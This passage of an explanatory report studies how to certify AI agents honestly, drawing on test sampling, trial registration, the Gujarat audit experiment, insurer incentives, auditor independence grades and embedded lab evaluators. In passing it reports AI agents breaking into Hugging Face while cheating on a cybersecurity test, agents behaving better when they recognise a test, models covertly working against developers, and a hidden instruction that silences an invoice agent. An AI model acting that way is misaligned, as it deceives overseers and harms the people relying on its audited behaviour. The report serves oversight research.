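1 − (1 − 0.222)³ ≈ 53%.

| Families drawn | Chance of a pass in one attempt | In three unlogged attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 53% |
| 6 | 13% | 35% |
| 7 | 7% | 19% |
| 8 | 2% | 7% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

It is better to include every family and draw scenarios at random within each. Testing five whole families of 100 scenarios takes 500 runs. If the certifier instead spreads 500 runs over all ten families, with 50 random scenarios from each, the refund agent passes only about 1% of the time, allowing for sampling error. Sampling from every family helps only with families that someone thought to put in the pool.

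### How close a fair sample comes

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's success rate on part of a benchmark estimates its success rate on the whole. They used published results from ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each, and compared ways of selecting tasks. The table shows the median error in the estimated success rate, in percentage points, when they used a fifth of the tasks.

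| How they chose the tasks | SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | USACO (307 programming problems) | TAU-bench Airline (50 dialogues with tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| From each category in turn | 1.8 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Hardest first, as judged by a language model on several factors | 25.8 | 29.3 | 14.0 |

A random sample doesn't favour high or low scores, but a small one can be far off. A fifth of TAU-bench Airline is only ten dialogues. It is the closest of the three benchmarks to the refund agent's work, but the agents tested on it typically failed 60% of the tasks, and results vary less when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 7.6%, the rate measured on a random 100 of 500 scenarios would be off by about 1.9 percentage points on average. That error is still large when the limit is only 2.6 points away, so a certifier would want more than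 100 scenarios.

Taking tasks from each category in turn gave the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks but did badly on USACO. The method also takes the longest task in each category first, so a vendor that can read the pool could work out which tasks will come up and prepare for those. Drawing at random within each category would avoid this, although Asgari and colleagues didn't test it.

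Testing an agent on the hardest tasks exposes more faults but makes the estimate of its failure rate much worse. On SWE-bench Verified, this method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with about 27 for a random sample. A vendor could use the same difficulty ranking to test its agent on the easiest tasks instead. A certifier could use a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a hard one to look for weaknesses, as long as the manifest states in advance which is which.

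Sampling also makes it cheaper to retest an agent after a change. Testing one coding agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified instead of all 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 points.

### Counting the attempts

The 53% figure holds only if nobody knows about the failed attempts. A certifier therefore has to log each attempt under the vendor's name before it starts, and decide in advance how many to allow.

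Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, apply this idea to AI research agents. Their Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an agent needed its experiments to reach a result, or whether other agents could have got there without them. In the main audits, 96 fresh agents receive the same starting information but no experimental results. If none of them matches the original score, then with 99% confidence the chance that another such agent would match it is at most

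1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 4.7%.

This bound would be invalid if the auditor could leave a successful agent out of the records and start another. The protocol therefore fixes the 96 slots in advance and records every attempt, including those that time out or produce invalid output. It also sets a total allowance for wrong conclusions, 5% in these audits, and divides it among the checks beforehand. An audit uses up its allowance as soon as it starts, even if no one finishes it.

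A certifier could treat retries in the same way, since they aren't harmful if the certifier plans for them. The earlier agent that handles 90% of scenarios correctly had a 45% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100 at least once in ten unreported attempts. If the certifier instead allows exactly three logged attempts and raises the pass mark to 97, that agent has only a 2.3% chance of passing at least once. An agent that handles 97% of scenarios correctly has about a 96% chance, compared with 92% for a single attempt at the old mark.

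Plans can also go wrong in unexpected ways. In an audit that used data about dry beans, one of the 96 agents created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the audit inconclusive under the original rules. After seeing the scores, Ning and colleagues changed the rule to tolerate such files, and the audit then passed. They report both verdicts and call the second one exploratory. If a certificate showed only the revised verdict, a buyer couldn't tell whether the rule was changed to fix a flaw or to get a pass.

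Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. Their protocol requires an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the secret tests and countersign the result before a certificate can be issued.

No log can record every rehearsal a vendor runs on its own machines. Buyers would often want these rehearsals, because a vendor that discovers a problem with forged approvals can fix it. Rehearsing without changing the agent doesn't improve its chances in a later random draw. The danger is that the agent learns the test scenarios without getting better at the job. This risk depends on how much of the scenario pool the vendor can see.

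### Secret and public pools

| | Secret pool | Public pool |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A leak helps whoever obtains the tests, and buyers may never find out | There is nothing to leak |
| Rehearsal | The vendor has to guess what the scenarios look like | The vendor can practise on the exact scenarios |
| Outside criticism | Only people with access can object that a family is missing | Anyone can object |

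Neither publishing the pool of test scenarios nor keeping it secret is clearly better. Models made gains from training on Chatbot Arena's data, which is a reason to keep scenarios secret. But if the refund agent's pool contained no forged approvals, a fraud specialist who could read it might notice within minutes, and the same gap could remain for years if the pool were secret.

A certifier could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the list of families and the number of scenarios in each, but keeping the scenarios themselves secret. It would commit to each scenario separately and, after the test, use a randomness beacon to select some to reveal. If critics read 50 of these scenarios and find no forged approvals, they can conclude from the 3 ÷ n rule, with 95% confidence, that scenarios with forged approvals make up less than about 6% of the pool. The certifier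 would then have to replace the 50, since vendors can read them too.

Another option is to publish a program that writes the tests. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, the parties agree on a generator that turns random numbers from the lottery into test inputs. A generator for refund requests could combine different customers, amounts, excuses and styles of forgery. Anyone could inspect the program and object to what it leaves out, but nobody would see the actual scenarios before the draw. Vendors would surely train their agents on its output. This matters less if the tests are varied enough that an agent can do well only by handling refunds properly, but such a generator would be hard to build.

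### What happened when medicine tried it

Medical researchers have been committing to their tests in advance for more than two decades. They use ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials that opened in 2000, to declare a trial's primary outcome, the one that will decide whether the treatment worked. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required registration before the first patient enrols.

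Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

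Another finding supports the idea that registration made the difference. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to make one of those the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

However, Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison can't establish cause, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The institute also became more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For instance, the later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo.

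The study's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Many of the researchers must have registered their trials partway through, so the study is better evidence about declaring outcomes before publication than about committing to them before a trial begins.

Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these difficulties. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, did this within reviews that pool several trials of the same treatment. Trials that weren't registered before they started tended to show larger benefits, with odds ratios about 19% lower (a lower ratio means a larger benefit). But the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against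 outcome reporting bias and spin* found no sign that registration had an effect in acupuncture, where 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones reported a significant result.

Registration may help less than hoped partly because researchers often depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined the results of dozens of earlier reviews and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies differ from their registration or protocol in at least one primary outcome. Some researchers may have disclosed the change, which would make it harmless.

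Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials in five leading journals as they were published and sent correction letters about 58 of them. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the reports of the 67 trials they checked omitted 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change. These changes may not be random, since *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2024 study of stroke trials in which omissions were associated with negative findings and additions with positive ones.

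Many researchers also register their trials late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined a sample of stomach, bowel and liver trials published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 86% of the trials, but they registered a fifth of those after the trial had begun. A certifier would have the same problem if it accepted a manifest after the first test run.

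So publishing a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. Even reminding people to look at it may not be enough, since one experiment in which journals' peer reviewers were sent information about each study's registration found no effect. Certifiers of AI agents should find checking easier, because software can compare a manifest with a set of receipts, whereas a medical registration is mostly prose that someone has to compare with an article. Zhu and Chang's verifier took about 32 milliseconds to check all 30 runs, but someone still has to refuse the certificate when a receipt is missing.

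Private rehearsal is a bigger problem for agents than for drugs. A drug company can't secretly run a large heart trial ten times and register the eleventh, because each trial takes years and needs thousands of patients. The refund agent's vendor can run 1,000 scenarios overnight for a few dollars, so a manifest probably restricts the vendor less than registration restricts a drug company.

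## What makes a paid auditor report honestly

An auditor can follow a published test plan exactly and still favor the vendor that pays for the audit, for instance by testing the agent with forged approvals that any agent would spot. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and compare them with the rest.

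Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, it made four changes:

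1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

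Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the ordinary plants. Only 56% of these repeat readings met the pollution standard, but the auditors had reported compliance for about 85%. Many of the false reports were just below the limit. For dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

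The four changes together cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants under the new rules also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings that met the standard rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold,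 so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treated half got all of them. They offer two clues, neither from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated became more accurate even at ordinary plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks.

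They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people who repeat the readings begin to collude with the auditors.

### From smokestacks to refund agents

Repeat checks should be much cheaper for AI agents than for factories, because nobody has to travel and a second tester could rerun 200 of the refund agent's 1,000 scenarios for a few dollars of computing.

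The difficulty is deciding what to measure. Two honest testers can write very different forged approvals for their tests, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents together.

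A checker who reruns the auditor's own scenarios can catch invented or miscounted results, but not scenarios that were too easy. Fresh scenarios can expose easy ones, but the two results will also differ by chance. If the auditor runs 1,000 scenarios and the checker runs 200 on an agent with a true failure rate of 7.6%, the difference between their results has a standard error of about two percentage points. A lenient auditor who reports 4.9% would be 2.7 points too low, which is too small a gap to justify an accusation.

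Many audits together tell more. If the checker repeats 20 of the same auditor's audits, the standard error of the average difference is

2 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.45 points

and an average gap of 2.7 points is far too large to be luck. It could still be an honest disagreement about how devious customers are. The certifier can settle that by making both testers draw from one pool of scenarios, although somebody then has to write a good pool.

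Published failure rates would also let buyers check for results clustered just under the limit, as was done in Gujarat. If most certified agents scored between 4.5% and 5% against a limit of 5%, buyers should be suspicious, although vendors might simply have improved their agents until they barely passed. Plants in Gujarat might likewise have cleaned up only as much as the law required, but the repeat readings ruled out that explanation.

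Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters only on that day. An AI agent may similarly behave better when it recognises a test. A surprise check of the agent's live refund decisions would catch this.

The experiment depended on a regulator with power over the plants. Under AIUC-1, AIUC could assign its accredited auditors at random and pay them from pooled fees, but vendors who disliked the arrangement could move to another scheme. AIUC also runs the adversarial tests itself, so someone else would have to repeat a sample of those tests too.

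Scholl objected that random assignment would end competition between auditors. Paying for accuracy partly answers this, since auditors in Gujarat could earn more by being more accurate than others. But it rewards an auditor for agreeing with the checker. An auditor who invented a new kind of forgery and found more failures than the checker would look inaccurate, so a certifier would need to reward discoveries separately.

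### What an insurer stands to lose

Insurance could also make leniency expensive, provided that whoever decides to be lenient bears enough of the loss. An insurer that certifies agents loses money by passing a weak agent when

added chance of a claim × size of the claim × share of the loss it keeps > income from the extra certificate.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that passing the agent adds one percentage point to the chance of a $50 million claim, and that the extra certificate brings in $200,000. An insurer that keeps the whole loss expects leniency to cost it $500,000, so it has good reason to be strict. One that keeps a tenth of the loss expects leniency to cost it $50,000, so it comes out $150,000 ahead by being lenient. An insurer that keeps 40% would break even.

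| Situation | Expected cost of leniency | More than $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer keeps the whole loss | $500,000 | Yes |
| The policy pays at most $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| Another insurer takes over 90% of the loss | $50,000 | No |
| The policy excludes this kind of failure | $0 | No |
| The insurer keeps the whole loss, but the added chance is only 0.1% | $50,000 | No |

An insurer with only $5 million in capital is in much the same position as one that keeps a tenth of the loss, because it goes bankrupt before it can pay the rest.

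Harm to outsiders weakens the incentive further, because the formula counts only losses that become claims. Suppose an agent leaks personal data and costs thousands of people $50 million in total, but most of them never find out whose agent was responsible. If the victims recover a fifth of that, the insurer's expected cost is $100,000 and leniency is profitable again. The last row of the table is just as worrying, because even full exposure to the losses from a rare disaster isn't enough to deter leniency.

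Auditors' pay can depend on their accuracy even when no disaster occurs. The Gujarat auditors could lose money if a college repeated a reading a few weeks later and found the original inaccurate, whether or not the pollution had harmed anyone who could sue.

### Three grades of independence

An auditor can be financially independent and still depend on the vendor for its software or its evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading each of these three kinds of independence from 0 to 3. The "substrate" in the title is everything technical that an AI system depends on, including its model, tools, guardrails and host.

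| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could still falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, prompts, guardrails, tools and host | The agent |
| 1 | Another team with the same bosses | Tools, guardrails or host, but not the model version | The operator, host or model provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The model provider, if it invents records before anyone commits to them |
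| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays it, with enforceable rights of access | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data independently | Someone who breaks the sealed processor or its keys |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a dishonest vendor needs only one weakness, which an average would conceal. A captured auditor can sign anything, an AI auditor built on the agent's own model may share its blind spots, and altered logs can support any story. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but if it uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work, the overall grade is 0.

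Suppose the refund agent's vendor pays an outside auditor, runs the tests in a sealed processor, and uses the agent's underlying model, with the same tools and guardrails, to judge the transcripts. The grades are 2, 0 and 3, so the audit scores 0 overall. The sealed processor is still useful, but the judgement it faithfully records comes from an AI that may be fooled by forged approvals as easily as the agent is.

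If a vendor refuses to disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. An AI system may collect evidence, but a named person must sign the opinion and be free to refuse. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least 2 on every scale for high-risk systems, and at least 3 for control and evidence if safety is critical.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the lowest-grade rule assumes a 2 for control is worth about as much as a 2 for evidence, which nobody has shown. The top grade for control also depends on who pays the auditor, not on what the payer wants. An auditor appointed by an insurer could get a 3 even if the insurer keeps only a tenth of the loss and prefers more certificates to better ones.

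The grades also don't show whether the auditor asked the right questions. A test that omits forged approvals could get 3 on every scale, and would then provide what Ghanem and Al-Bander call "well-attested irrelevance". They therefore want each important record to include a separate statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

### AI auditors that miss the same things

Having several AI models review each transcript, as CAISI does, helps less than one might expect if they make the same mistakes.

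Suppose the agent and its AI auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always miss the same faults). The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If p is 10%, this is 1% when the misses are unrelated and 10% when they always coincide. In the second case, the auditor adds nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a panel. If n reviewers all have the same correlation with one another, together they are worth

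n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. Those judges were rating text and not auditing agents, so the figure for audits could be higher or lower.

Using reviewers from different vendors therefore helps, but doesn't make them independent, because even reviewers with nothing in common find the same cases hard. In a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

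A simple fixed rule can sometimes do better than another model. The refund agent's auditor could look up each approval in the shop's records, which a well-written forgery can't change. This check would miss any problem its author didn't anticipate, so it works best alongside reviewers who read the transcripts.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what their model implies for an agent that checks invoices. One of the faults is a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising an alarm.

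| Audit | Grades | Chance of finding and reporting this fault if the agent missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different model and fixed rules, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different model and fixed rules, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |

In these figures, changing the auditor's model matters much more than hiring an outside firm. But Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the inputs instead of measuring them, so the table is not evidence about real audits. For example, they assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds.

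### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The companies that build the largest models have recently tried another way to make outside scrutiny more independent. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a post evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

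In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated and spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

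Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
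| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which outsiders usually can't.

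This is much less than an employee can see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

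The pilots also cover narrow subjects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes them but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is smaller than the broad survey METR had proposed.

Evaluators' freedom to publish has improved since June, at least in stated policy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It now says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

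Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the gap affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so in both cases a reader would at least know that something was missing.

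Employees may still be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of the three believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals might hesitate to tell Apollo about a problem.

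How embedded evaluators should be paid is unsettled. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding firms with such ties. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

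On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, Faculty gets a 2 for control. The self-funded non-profits would be harder to place, because they don't take the company's money but get access only if the company allows it. Neither Faculty nor the non-profits have the enforceable access that a 3 requires. If the evaluators rely on the company's ordinary logs, the evidence grade is 1, because the company could have altered those logs.

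The announced pilots also lack the safeguards added in Gujarat. The company picks its assessors, there is no central pool, and the four assessors mostly examine different things, so none repeats another's work. They may well do excellent work anyway, since they have reputations to protect and several are non-profits. But a company that dislikes the results can decline to renew the arrangement.

The pilots cover models and their developers, not agents that other companies build on those models. The refund agent's vendor could learn something from them about the model it licenses, but nothing about the agent's prompt or payment tools.

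### Rotation, liability and public money

Forced rotation is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. Gujarat already had it before the experiment, and 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. Rotation therefore isn't enough when the client picks the next auditor, since a firm that has to leave one plant can use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. It may still help, but nobody compared plants with and without it.

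Rotation also has a drawback when clients are complicated. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. An agent that answers questions about returns could get a new auditor every year, but an evaluator may be most useful to a laboratory after spending six weeks learning how it trains its models.

Liability works like the insurance formula, with a fine or damages in place of the claim. If leniency earns an auditor $200,000, a fine as large as the $745,000 in Scholl's FTX example deters it only if the chance of having to pay exceeds

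200,000 ÷ 745,000 ≈ 27%.

Few lenient auditors face odds like that, especially when they can defend every test they chose. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors for false reports, but the threat evidently didn't worry them much. Liability might work better if a court could compare the auditor's result with a repeat test, because the dispute would be about a number instead of the auditor's motives.

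Making developers liable could help indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for its failures has more reason to want a strict audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case is too recent to show whether such lawsuits change what companies ask of their auditors.

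The evidence on how the choice of payer affects reports is somewhat better. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Paying auditors more doesn't seem to be enough without supervision. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Public funding for AI auditors would therefore probably have to come with repeat checks and a legal right of access that stops the company from choosing who comes in. The Gujarat pool was research money, so the experiment doesn't show whether a government would keep paying for such a system, or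 whether vendors would lobby to cut the repeat checks first.
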